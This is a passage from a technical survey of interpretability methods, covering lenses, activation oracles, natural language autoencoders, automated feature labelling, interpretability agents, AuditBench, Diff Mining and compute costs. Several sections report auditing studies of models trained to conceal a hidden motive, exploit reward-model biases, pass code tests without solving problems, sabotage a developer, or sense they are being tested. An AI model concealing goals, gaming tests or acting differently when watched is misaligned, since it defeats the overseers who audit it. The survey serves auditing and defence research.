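Larger models need more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. Nobody can read 286,000 descriptions for one token, however clear each one is. Explaining a single behaviour may take far fewer neurons, since these counts cover everything the model needs to predict ordinary text. inneratom-ai also credits Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be both sparse and faithful.

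Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also defend neurons, based on what they output rather than what activates them. They describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes "John" in response to two seemingly unrelated inputs, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other a question about a Gospel, where "John" is the apostle. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

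None of this rules out superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a neuron can respond to several concepts without superposition. If one concept sets two neurons to (1, 1) and another sets them to (1, −1), the first neuron responds to both, although there are only as many concepts as neurons. A neuron that responds to several concepts is therefore weak evidence for superposition. The residual stream may still have superposition even when an MLP block's neurons are easy to interpret, because the stream usually has fewer dimensions than the block has neurons.

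The practical case for neurons is stronger than the theoretical one. They need no training, and they outperform SAE features in MIB's tests of named variables. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods. The neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually not as well as a classifier trained on labelled examples. It therefore makes sense to look at the neurons before training an SAE. Developers of closed models would have to repeat this work themselves because, as testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, outsiders don't know whether the results apply to architectures that aren't public.

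### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

Vocabulary readouts avoid the labelling problem because their output is already words. For the residual stream h at an earlier layer and the final matrix U, the logit lens computes

softmax(U · norm(h)),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling.

The logit lens assumes that the earlier layer stores concepts in the same directions as the last one. Suppose the final matrix of a tiny model maps the first number in the stream to "spider" and the second to "web", but a late block swaps the two numbers. A state of (1, 0) before the swap leads the model to output "web", while the logit lens gives "spider". In real models, the logit lens works well in late layers but poorly in early ones.

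The Jacobian lens corrects for such changes. Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, it averages the derivatives of the final residual stream with respect to the stream at that layer:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t).

The average covers 1,000 prompts, every position t, and every position t′ from t onwards. The readout is softmax(U · norm(Jh)). In the tiny model, J swaps the two numbers, so the lens correctly gives "web". If J changed nothing, the result would be the logit lens.

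A derivative from a single prompt would mix the model's general tendency to mention a concept with the way it uses the concept in that prompt. Averaging over many prompts is meant to isolate the general tendency. The lens can therefore pick up words that the model could output later but isn't about to. An older alternative, the tuned lens, learns a map from each layer to the model's final prediction, but it tends to show the final answer and miss the intermediate steps.

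### Testing whether the model uses those words

Each token has its own direction in the Jacobian lens, so researchers can swap two concepts without changing the rest of the activation. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Anthropic's researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, such swaps produced the expected answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

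Swapping the "spider" direction took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer "8", which suggests that the model used the animal to find the number. If the "spider" direction had contained some of the answer, both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

The researchers also tested whether the lens had captured the part of the concept that matters. They built a separate vector for each intermediate concept by averaging activations over prompts that implied it. They then split each vector into a combination of up to 25 lens directions and a remainder, and swapped each part on 90 questions.

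| What they swapped | Answer changed as expected |
|---|---|
| The lens directions of the two words | 60% |
| The part of the vector made of lens directions | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's lens directions held at their original values | 6% |

The part made of lens directions typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the vector's variance but had most of the effect. The model does seem to pass the information through these directions, because when the researchers blocked them, the rest of the vector lost most of its effect too (last row). The swap alone couldn't show this. The lens picks directions for their effect on the output, so the swap could have worked through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, as in Makelov and colleagues' toy network.

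A word can still appear in the readout without affecting the task. Anthropic's researchers gave the model Spanish passages and swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it kept writing in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. "Spanish" had appeared in the readout about as often in both tasks. The model can also use a concept that doesn't appear in the readout. It must have tracked the length of lines to wrap text at the right width, but no numbers appeared in the readout until a question required the count.

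The lens also produces mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and it covers only concepts with single-token names unless it is extended. Newer versions are designed to reduce the noise. The R-lens uses propagation rules in the backward pass, much as RelP does for attribution patching. In the October 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe the J++ lens, which adopts those rules, sorts activations into clusters and computes a separate J for each. It combines the Js using learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. They report that it finds intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens.

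Most of the causal evidence comes from Anthropic's own models. The company also published three invited commentaries, by Dehaene and Naccache, by Butlin and colleagues, and by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Nanda's commentary includes an independent replication of some findings on an open-weight model.

### Activation oracles and their questions

An activation-to-text decoder can write a sentence such as "The user is probably a native Russian speaker", an idea that is hard to express as a list of tokens.

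An activation oracle learns from questions with known answers. For example, a conversation might begin with an instruction to talk about quantum mechanics. Researchers save an activation from later in the conversation, ask the oracle what the assistant will discuss, and train it to answer correctly. They can only make these examples when they already know something about what the activation should contain, so the oracle has to generalise from a narrow range of cases to the ones investigators care about.

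The question can also suggest the answer. If someone asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can make a plausible guess without reading the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that simply rewording a question raised or lowered their scores by up to 10%. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle confidently gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. The team used a minimal training recipe, so better oracles may have these problems less often.

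### How a natural language autoencoder learns

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, don't require questions or known answers. An NLA consists of two language models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer is a copy of the model under study that receives an activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor is a copy of the model's layers up to the one the activation came from. It takes only the description as input and outputs an estimate of the activation.

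If h is the activation, z the verbalizer's description and R(z) the reconstruction, training minimises

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

1 − L / average of ‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1.

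The loss doesn't require the description to make sense, and in early runs the score sometimes rose while the text turned into gibberish. The researchers therefore use a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes what a language model might be thinking about at the end of each. The verbalizer then learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This gives a score of about 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning raises to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty also discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from readable text.

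The readable descriptions could still have contained a hidden code shared by the two models. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

Good reconstruction doesn't show that the model uses what the description mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and at the line break the NLA's description already mentions a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words such as "carrots" to "cheese". They then reconstructed activations from both versions, took the difference Δ, and changed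 the model's activation to

h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖.

With a large enough α, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and usually chose "mouse" or "house". The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it did in Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

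The edited text contained the word "mouse", so Δ may only have made the model more likely to write that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The model was told to give a random odd number but also that even numbers would earn a reward, and it nearly always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, and was more effective at this than a random vector. This is better evidence that the description captured a belief that led to the answer, though the behaviour was fragile and didn't seem to occur through Anthropic's public service.

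Both experiments test the reconstructor more directly than the verbalizer. They show that the reconstructor can turn "mouse" or "penalty" into an effective steering vector, but they don't rule out that the verbalizer guessed "rabbit" from "carrot".

### When the description invents details

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model has read. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check the statements in these descriptions. Statements about the general theme were true more often than specific ones, and even the false statements were usually related to the text.

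Statements that also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true statement hurt the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to judge individual statements, so this test is less useful than checking for repetition. More training didn't reduce the rate of false statements, which stayed roughly flat.

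Readers can check statements about the text against the text, but they have no such check for statements about the model's internal reasoning. Nobody knows whether the two kinds of statement are wrong equally often.

### The hidden motive in an auditing game

NLAs can still be useful if they give an investigator the right idea. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on the model from Marks and colleagues' auditing game, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training data included synthetic documents about an invented research paper. The paper listed 52 biases supposedly shared by reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One was a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover that the model behaved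 oddly in order to exploit these biases.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without access to the training data found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and less than 3% without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. SAEs revealed individual habits, for example through a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. Both the SAE and the NLA had trained on general text that didn't include the synthetic documents.

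This is a clear improvement, but the agents with an NLA still failed at least 85% of the time. They also had help that a real auditor might lack, because the researchers trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned specific biases but never the motive. When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the synthetic documents, searching alone worked well and the NLA added nothing. When they could search all of the training data, the NLA raised their success rate.

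### Reading an activation or guessing from it

A decoder is a capable language model, so it may infer things that the model under study never did. An activation holds a lot of information about the text so far. For example, the verbalizer could use that information to recognise a safety test and report that the model suspects one. The warm start may encourage this, because its summaries are another model's guesses based on the text alone. A linear probe or an SAE encoder is much too simple to make such inferences.

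The verbalizer also starts as a copy of the model, so it begins with the same stored information. In the auditing game, the NLA sometimes named the invented study, and that information could only have come from the copied weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the NLA's training brought it out. Naming the study helps the auditor either way, but it doesn't prove that the model was representing the study at that moment.

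The most relevant experiments looked at models that suspect they are being tested but don't say so. The NLA's output indicated such suspicion on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in under 1% of ordinary conversations on Claude's website. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic tended to lower the rate. Neither result rules out the objection, because a decoder that guessed from the text would show the same pattern.

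Steering provides better evidence. The researchers kept the prompts unchanged and added a vector for "this is a test" to the model's activations, or subtracted it. On all six evaluations, suspicion in the NLA's reports increased when the vector was added and decreased when it was subtracted, even on the two where the model's own output never expressed any. The reports therefore depend on something in the activations besides the prompt. This doesn't show that they are right without steering, and the researchers advise against treating them as probabilities.

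The most direct control would be to give another model only the text and see whether it reaches the same conclusions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model with the full text would probably do well on all five evaluations they used to track the NLA's training. The NLA's scores on these evaluations show that its descriptions become more informative, but not that they contain anything a careful reader of the text would miss.

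In conversations where Opus 4.6 switched languages, the NLA's descriptions kept referring to the user's supposed native language long before the model used it, often before the prompt contained any plausible clue. In one case, the model answered in Russian even after the researchers replaced the word "vodka" in the prompt with "champagne". They came to suspect faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language, and they found matching examples when they searched the training data.

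## Automating the work and checking what the automation reports

An interpretability study usually has five steps: choosing a behaviour, building pairs of contrasting inputs, locating the parts of the model responsible, describing what those parts do, and validating the description. Software already does most of the locating, as in automated circuit search. Language models can now attempt the other four steps, with mixed success.

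To choose a behaviour to study, a developer can have an agent (a language model that uses tools over many steps) hold hundreds of conversations with a model and report anything strange. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that found 7 of 10 behaviours planted in test models. Another agent wrote tests of how often a model shows a given behaviour, and 88% of them measured what they were supposed to. Agents also write their own contrasting inputs and can produce descriptions in bulk, but they have the most trouble with validation.

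### Labelling features

An SAE can have millions of features, far too many for people to label. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a typical automatic procedure:

1. Run the model and its SAE on 10 million tokens of ordinary text and record where each feature activates.
2. Pick 40 short passages that activate a feature, and mark the words responsible.
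3. Show the passages to a language model and ask for a short description.
4. Give a language model only the description, and test whether it can predict the feature's activations on other passages.

Showing the labelling model only the passages with the strongest activations tends to give a precise label that fails on weaker ones, while sampling passages from the whole range can give a vague label. The choice of labelling model mattered less than the choice of passages. Labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored little better than those from Llama 3.1 70B, and both were similar to human labels.

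The test in the last step can use any of several scores. The table gives each score's rank correlation with human ratings of 81 labels, and the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each. The costs assume Llama 70B as the scorer, except for the embedding score, which uses a much smaller model.

| Score | What the scoring model does | Correlation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation at every token | 0.60 | $3,600 to $18,700 |
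| Detection | Decides whether a passage activates the feature | 0.59 | $588 |
| Fuzzing | Decides whether the right words are marked | 0.69 | $676 |
| Surprisal | Predicts the passage with and without the label | 0.34 | – |
| Embedding | Measures how similar the label and passage are | 0.32 | $50 |

The score also depends on the choice of passages that don't activate the feature. Suppose a feature activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", and the test has 100 passages that activate it, half with each word, and 100 that don't. The label "stop after don't" is too narrow and scores 75%, because it gets 50 of the first group and all of the second right. The label "the word stop" is too broad, but it scores nearly 100% if the second group is random text, which rarely contains "stop". If every passage in the second group contains "stop" in some other phrase, the same label scores 50%, no better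 than guessing.

### What labels cost

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, estimated in July 2024 that labelling and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. Most of the saving comes from scoring labels by detection or fuzzing instead of simulation. At Claude's prices, writing a million labels cost $3,400, and scoring them cost $96,000 by simulation but $2,540 by detection or fuzzing.

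However, EleutherAI's token counts cover only five test passages per feature. At Paulo and colleagues' rates for 100 passages, detection alone would cost about $8,800 for 1.5 million features with Llama and $82,500 with Claude. They estimate that writing a million labels with Llama costs $200, so testing the labels this thoroughly with Llama costs about 30 times as much as writing them. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) similarly reports spending $5 to write 540 labels and $45 to score them. Prices have changed since then, so these ratios are more useful than the totals.

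### Labels that miss what a feature does

The scores in the table measure how well a label predicts when a feature activates, but a user may want to know how the feature affects the output. Paulo and colleagues found a Gemma-2 feature with a detection score of only 0.6, where guessing would give about 0.5. The passages that activated it had no simple pattern, but activating it made the model write words related to reputation.

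Their intervention score tests such effects. They steer the model with the feature, show the resulting text to a scoring model, and measure how much more probable the label becomes:

S = average of [log p(label | steered text) − log p(label | ordinary text)].

If steering doubles the label's probability, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. Very strong steering can make any feature look easy to explain, for instance by making the model repeat one word, so scores are comparable only between interventions that change the output probabilities by the same amount. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so some features that seem meaningless may just need a different kind of label.

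*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) labels each feature using the tokens it promotes. These labels captured the feature's effects better than labels based on activating text, and combining the two sources worked best for predicting both activations and effects. Labels based on promoted tokens can still miss an effect that passes through later features, as with the two "green" features in Anthropic's steering experiment.

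A low score is also ambiguous, because the feature may have no clear meaning or the labelling model may have failed to find it. EleutherAI's *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* avoids this problem by adapting the scores so that they need no written label. That makes it easier to compare SAEs, but someone investigating a particular behaviour still needs to know what the features mean.

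### Agents that may already know the answer

Explaining a circuit takes more than labelling its parts one by one, because the parts work together. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on six circuits that human researchers had already explained. The agent could patch activations, apply the logit lens and inspect attention, and it made about 14 tool calls per component. Its explanations often matched the published ones, but the same model did about as well when it read a fixed set of results instead of running its own experiments.

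Some of the answers may also have been in the agent's training data. Claude listed the heads in the published IOI circuit and their roles when asked directly, without running any experiments. GPT-5, which judged the explanations, also showed signs of recalling the circuit. Any recall by the agent would have been hard to spot in its work, because it never mentioned recognising the task, usually didn't use the original paper's terms and still made mistakes.

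Haklay and colleagues mixed the agent's experimental results with scrambled ones to measure how much it relied on memory. Accuracy barely fell until more than about 70% of the results were scrambled, then dropped sharply, so memory alone can't explain the agent's success. Memory may still have helped when fewer results were scrambled, although the agent might have recognised the real pattern in the remaining results.

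Published answers aren't always right. One paper described a head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but on 150 ordinary texts, that token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that reported this accurately would lose marks for disagreeing with the paper.

Haklay and colleagues therefore also tested the agent's groupings of heads without using the published answers. They swapped weights between two heads and measured how much the model's output changed, which should be very little if the heads do the same job. On a scale from −1 to 1, the agent's groupings averaged between −0.13 and 0.07 on five tasks, compared with −0.28 to −0.18 for random groupings and 0.02 to 0.21 for the published ones. The score measures only whether heads belong together, so a good grouping can still have the wrong description.

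### Circuits that no paper has explained

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) reduced the risk of recall by using 84 small transformers built to carry out known programs, such as calculating the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Its agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a role for it, and tests the proposal with an intervention. If the test fails, HyVE tries again, up to three times. The table compares HyVE's results across four underlying models. Human raters scored the soundness of HyVE's planned tests from 0 to 2 on a sample of 17 components.

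| Model | Role category correct | Task described correctly | Code ran without error | Soundness of tests | API cost per circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 1.71 | $0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 1.24 | $1.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1.41 | $0.40 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 25% | 62% | 0.71 | Self-hosted |

The three commercial models nearly always proposed roles that fitted their observations, so most failures came in later steps. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but its code crashed almost half the time. Claude wrote reliable code for tests that often failed to rule out other explanations.

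Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. It intervened on the model in only 15 cases, and in four it guessed from the examples without loading the model. Yet it described the task correctly about 77% of the time, as often as HyVE did with the same underlying model, so a benchmark that scores only the final answer doesn't show whether the agent tested its explanation or guessed.

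Success on these small circuits may not carry over to ordinary models. On a ten-component circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers, HyVE described eight components correctly with Claude, six with GPT-5.4 and one with Gemini. Gemini often treated a component as a cause of the answer just because the logit lens showed the answer in the component's output. With Claude, HyVE's first hypothesis about one head was that it was a main carrier of the third number, but removing it had no effect. HyVE then proposed that the head was a backup and confirmed this by removing it together with the two heads that normally carry that number.

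### Finding a feature for a concept

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer agents on searching an SAE's 131,072 Gemma-2 features for the best one for a given concept, such as cats, tax filings or text in Portuguese. The agents wrote their own test sentences and saw which features activated on them.

The best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 for choosing features that distinguish the concept from similar ones, close to the 98.9 for features chosen by experts. For steering, the best agent scored 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the experts' features. The steering comparison disadvantages the agents because they could measure activations but couldn't test steering before submitting a feature, while some of the expert features came from public steering presets.

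Claude Opus 5 could design a good control but didn't always read the result correctly, so some of its mistakes had nothing to do with missing tools. On one task, it rejected a supposed cat feature after finding that the feature also activated on "copycat" and "catalytic converter". On another, it compared a Portuguese sentence with its English and Spanish translations, but then chose a feature that activated more strongly on the English (4.50) than on the Portuguese (3.81).

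### AuditBench

In these tests, the agent knows which circuit or concept to study, but an auditor often doesn't. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares tools for finding an unknown behaviour, using 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic.

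Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model to hide the behaviour, using one of two methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on answers in which it doesn't confess. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) also penalises answers in which it does, and works better. Sheshadri and colleagues report that KTO cut confessions from about 51% to 2% for models trained on documents, and from about 9% to 1% for those trained on conversations.

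The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model in every set-up, and in most it had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each model and set-up.

| Additional tool | How it works | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | The agent writes the start of the model's answer, has the model write the user's message, or has it continue plain text | 34.5% to 35.0% |
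| Scaffolded prefilling | Another language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs and collects the results | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | The same, for user messages | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | The same, for plain text | 58.0% |
| Petri summaries | Reports on 50 conversations held by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Answers steered towards honesty, shown beside normal ones | 22.3% |

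The other four tools were a second steering vector, SAE features, the logit lens and an activation oracle. The five white-box tools (these four and honesty steering) raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and with the weaker method of concealment, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points on the KTO models. On the hardest models, which were trained on example conversations and with KTO, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved success by more than 2.1 points.

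The comparison puts some of the white-box tools at a disadvantage. The agent could guide the scaffolded tools with a hint, but the SAE, logit lens and oracle tools gave it only results from 50 fixed prompts. The agent, Haiku 4.5, is also a small model, and a stronger one might have made better use of the same evidence. White-box tools can help agents, as natural language autoencoders did in the search for a hidden motive, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also reports no clear gain from activation oracles.

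### Why a good tool may not help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also gave the tools' output directly to a language model, without the agent. Some tools that revealed useful evidence in this test didn't help the agent, a problem the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

One reason is that the agent didn't use the tools enough. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never called it. The scaffolded version did better partly because a single call produced many varied samples.

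Tools can also distract the agent. With Petri summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as without them. Petri helped it find models that defer to users' mistakes (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but it found models that care strongly about animal welfare in fewer runs (37, down from 60). Honesty steering sometimes made models confess to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the agent then pursued these false leads.

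The agent also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One model was trained to write code that passes specific tests without solving the problem. The SAE tool showed features for the formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code. SAE features about AI governance did help it detect another model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1. With scaffolded text completion, it detected the bias in 15. The biased model was among the 12 on which the researchers had tuned their tools, so these results may overstate how well the tools work.

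### Diff Mining

An auditor who has a model from before and after fine-tuning can look directly for what changed. Diff Mining, which Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, introduced, compares the two models' logits on ordinary text. For each token v and context x, it computes

Δᵥ(x) = logit after fine-tuning − logit before.

With the suggested settings, it does this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position, and counts how often each token appears across the lists. The most frequent tokens give clues about what the model learned, even when the texts are unrelated to it.

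Kocher and colleagues tried this on an open replication of the auditing-game model with 52 reward-model biases. The top tokens, which included "chocolate", "Kotlin" and many variants of "AI", related to at least a third of the biases. Different texts revealed different biases. For example, with Spanish or multilingual text, the top tokens included colour words, which match a bias towards naming colours in Spanish answers.

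The researchers already had the list of biases when they matched the tokens to them. An auditor without that list who sees "Kotlin" learns that something related to this programming language changed, but not that the model avoids a certain kind of variable. The tokens are leads for further tests. A GPT-5 agent identified the subject of fine-tuning better with Diff Mining's tokens than with those from an older method based on activation differences, even when two thirds of the training data was unrelated text.

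Diff Mining needs full logits from both models, which must share a tokenizer, but it doesn't need activations. It may miss behaviours without a characteristic vocabulary, such as agreeing with users who are wrong.

### Fewer human hours and more to check

Automation allows some comparisons that people can't do by hand. AuditBench's 13 set-ups required 11,648 investigations, and a human team can't repeat an audit once it knows the answer. But every investigation uses compute, and someone still has to decide which results to believe.

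A second agent can do some of the checking. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a system that proposes hypotheses, tests them with a library of 32 interpretability methods, and passes the results to a separate verification agent. In *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), agents check interpretability research against its code and data. One automated project had concluded that its circuit "strongly supports" the hypothesis, but the agents found that the circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance, which is worse than random. The check is less independent if both agents make the same mistakes or remember the same papers, as Claude and GPT-5 did with the IOI circuit.

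People can also share the work with an agent. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless models. The sabotaging models had not been trained to hide their sabotage, so this was an easier test than AuditBench.

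Khan and colleagues recommend keeping failed and unfinished experiments visible to human reviewers. A reviewer with little time can start by checking whether the agent intervened on the model, and whether any result would have made the agent reject its explanation.

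## Estimating compute cost and the effect of model size

An interpretability method can use compute to train a tool (such as a probe, dictionary or decoder), to investigate each new question, and to run the tool on every token it monitors.

total = one-off cost + questions × cost per question + tokens × cost per token

Exact patching requires no upfront compute, but it can take a lot for each question. An SAE takes a lot of compute to train and little to use afterwards, and researchers can skip the training if someone else has already trained a suitable one. For example, *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) reports that training transcoders took about 800 hours on Nvidia B200 GPUs, including debugging. Anyone who downloads those transcoders can repeat the paper's other experiments on a single GPU with 96 gigabytes of memory.

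### From parameters to GPU-hours

A forward pass takes about 2N operations per token in a model with N parameters, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. A backward pass takes another 2N to compute gradients for the activations, plus 2 for each parameter being trained. Most interpretability methods don't train the model's weights, so their backward passes take about as much compute as their forward passes.

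Converting operations into GPU hours requires a realistic speed, which can be calculated from figures in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026). It trained transcoders to capture what fine-tuning had changed in the MLP blocks of a model with 7.6 billion parameters. Training took four and a half days on two A100 GPUs and used an estimated 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations. Each GPU therefore performed about 6.2 × 10¹³ operations per second, or 2.2 × 10¹⁷ per hour, roughly a fifth of the chip's advertised maximum.

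### Counting passes

Mueller and colleagues give formulas for the number of passes each circuit method needs, based on the number of edges (n), layers (L) and steps along the path between two inputs (Z). The table lists approximate counts from these formulas for one pair of prompts with Z = 5, treating each attention head's query, key and value inputs as separate.

| Method | Passes | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3.1 8B |
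|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | n forward | 32,491 | 1,592,881 |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward | 3 | 3 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 2 forward, then Z forward and Z backward | 12 | 12 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 2 forward, then Z·L forward and Z·L backward | 122 | 322 |

Llama has about seven times as many heads and MLP blocks as GPT-2 Small, but 49 times as many edges, because nearly every component connects to all the later ones.

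### A worked budget

The next table estimates the cost of five jobs on a single A100 at the speed above. It assumes:

- 100 pairs of 20-token prompts for both kinds of patching;
- 2,000 labelled texts of 100 tokens each for the probe;
- an SAE on one layer, with 32 features for every number in the residual stream and 300 million training tokens, the amount that *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) used for GPT-2 Small;
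- an activation oracle trained on 22.6 million tokens, like the 27-billion-parameter oracle described at the start.

Training an SAE with P parameters on D tokens takes an estimated 2ND + 6PD FLOPs, where N is the number of parameters in the model that supplies the activations. Running the model to get activations takes 2ND, and training the SAE on them takes 6PD. Training the oracle takes about 4N FLOPs per token, since training updates only a small adapter.

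| Job | GPT-2 Small, operations | Time | 8B model, operations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 4 minutes | 5.1 × 10¹⁹ | 230 hours |
| EAP-IG-inputs, Z = 5 | 5.6 × 10¹² | 0.1 seconds | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ | 6 seconds |
| Linear probe | 4.7 × 10¹³ | 1 second | 3.2 × 10¹⁵ | 52 seconds |
| One SAE | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 37 minutes | 6.7 × 10¹⁸ | 30 hours |
| Activation oracle | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 3 minutes | 7.2 × 10¹⁷ | 3.3 hours |

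Most of these methods need 49 to 68 times as much compute on the larger model, but exact edge patching needs about 3,400 times as much because there are more edges to test and each test takes longer. Patching splits easily across machines, so 230 hours is practical for one important question, but it is hard to justify for a search that the user will repeat with different prompts.

The GPT-2 times are probably too low, because a small model with short prompts leaves much of a GPU idle unless the software runs many prompts at once. Loading the model would also take longer than several of these jobs. The GPT-2 oracle is there only for comparison, since a model that weak could hardly answer questions about activations.

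The SAE row depends heavily on the number of training tokens. With the 8 billion tokens that Google DeepMind used for many of its SAEs, the larger one would take about 800 hours instead of 30.

### What dictionaries have cost in practice

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity separately. Training them took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, and about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, according to Google DeepMind (2024). At the speed used in the worked budget, a fifth of GPT-3's training compute would take roughly 280,000 A100-hours.

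Most of that total comes from covering every layer at several widths and sparsity levels. Training a single SAE with 131,000 features took 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 activations on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that rate, 8 billion tokens took about a day, not counting the time to produce the activations.

Storage was another large expense. Saving 8 billion activations from one place in Gemma 2 9B takes about 100 tebibytes, and the whole project saved about 20 pebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues still found this worthwhile, because storing activations for 10 to 100 days usually costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. Generating them during training makes more sense for a user who already knows the exact settings, or who lacks disks that can supply more than a gibibyte per second. The project's successor needed about 110 petabytes of storage and trained over a trillion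 parameters in total, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025).

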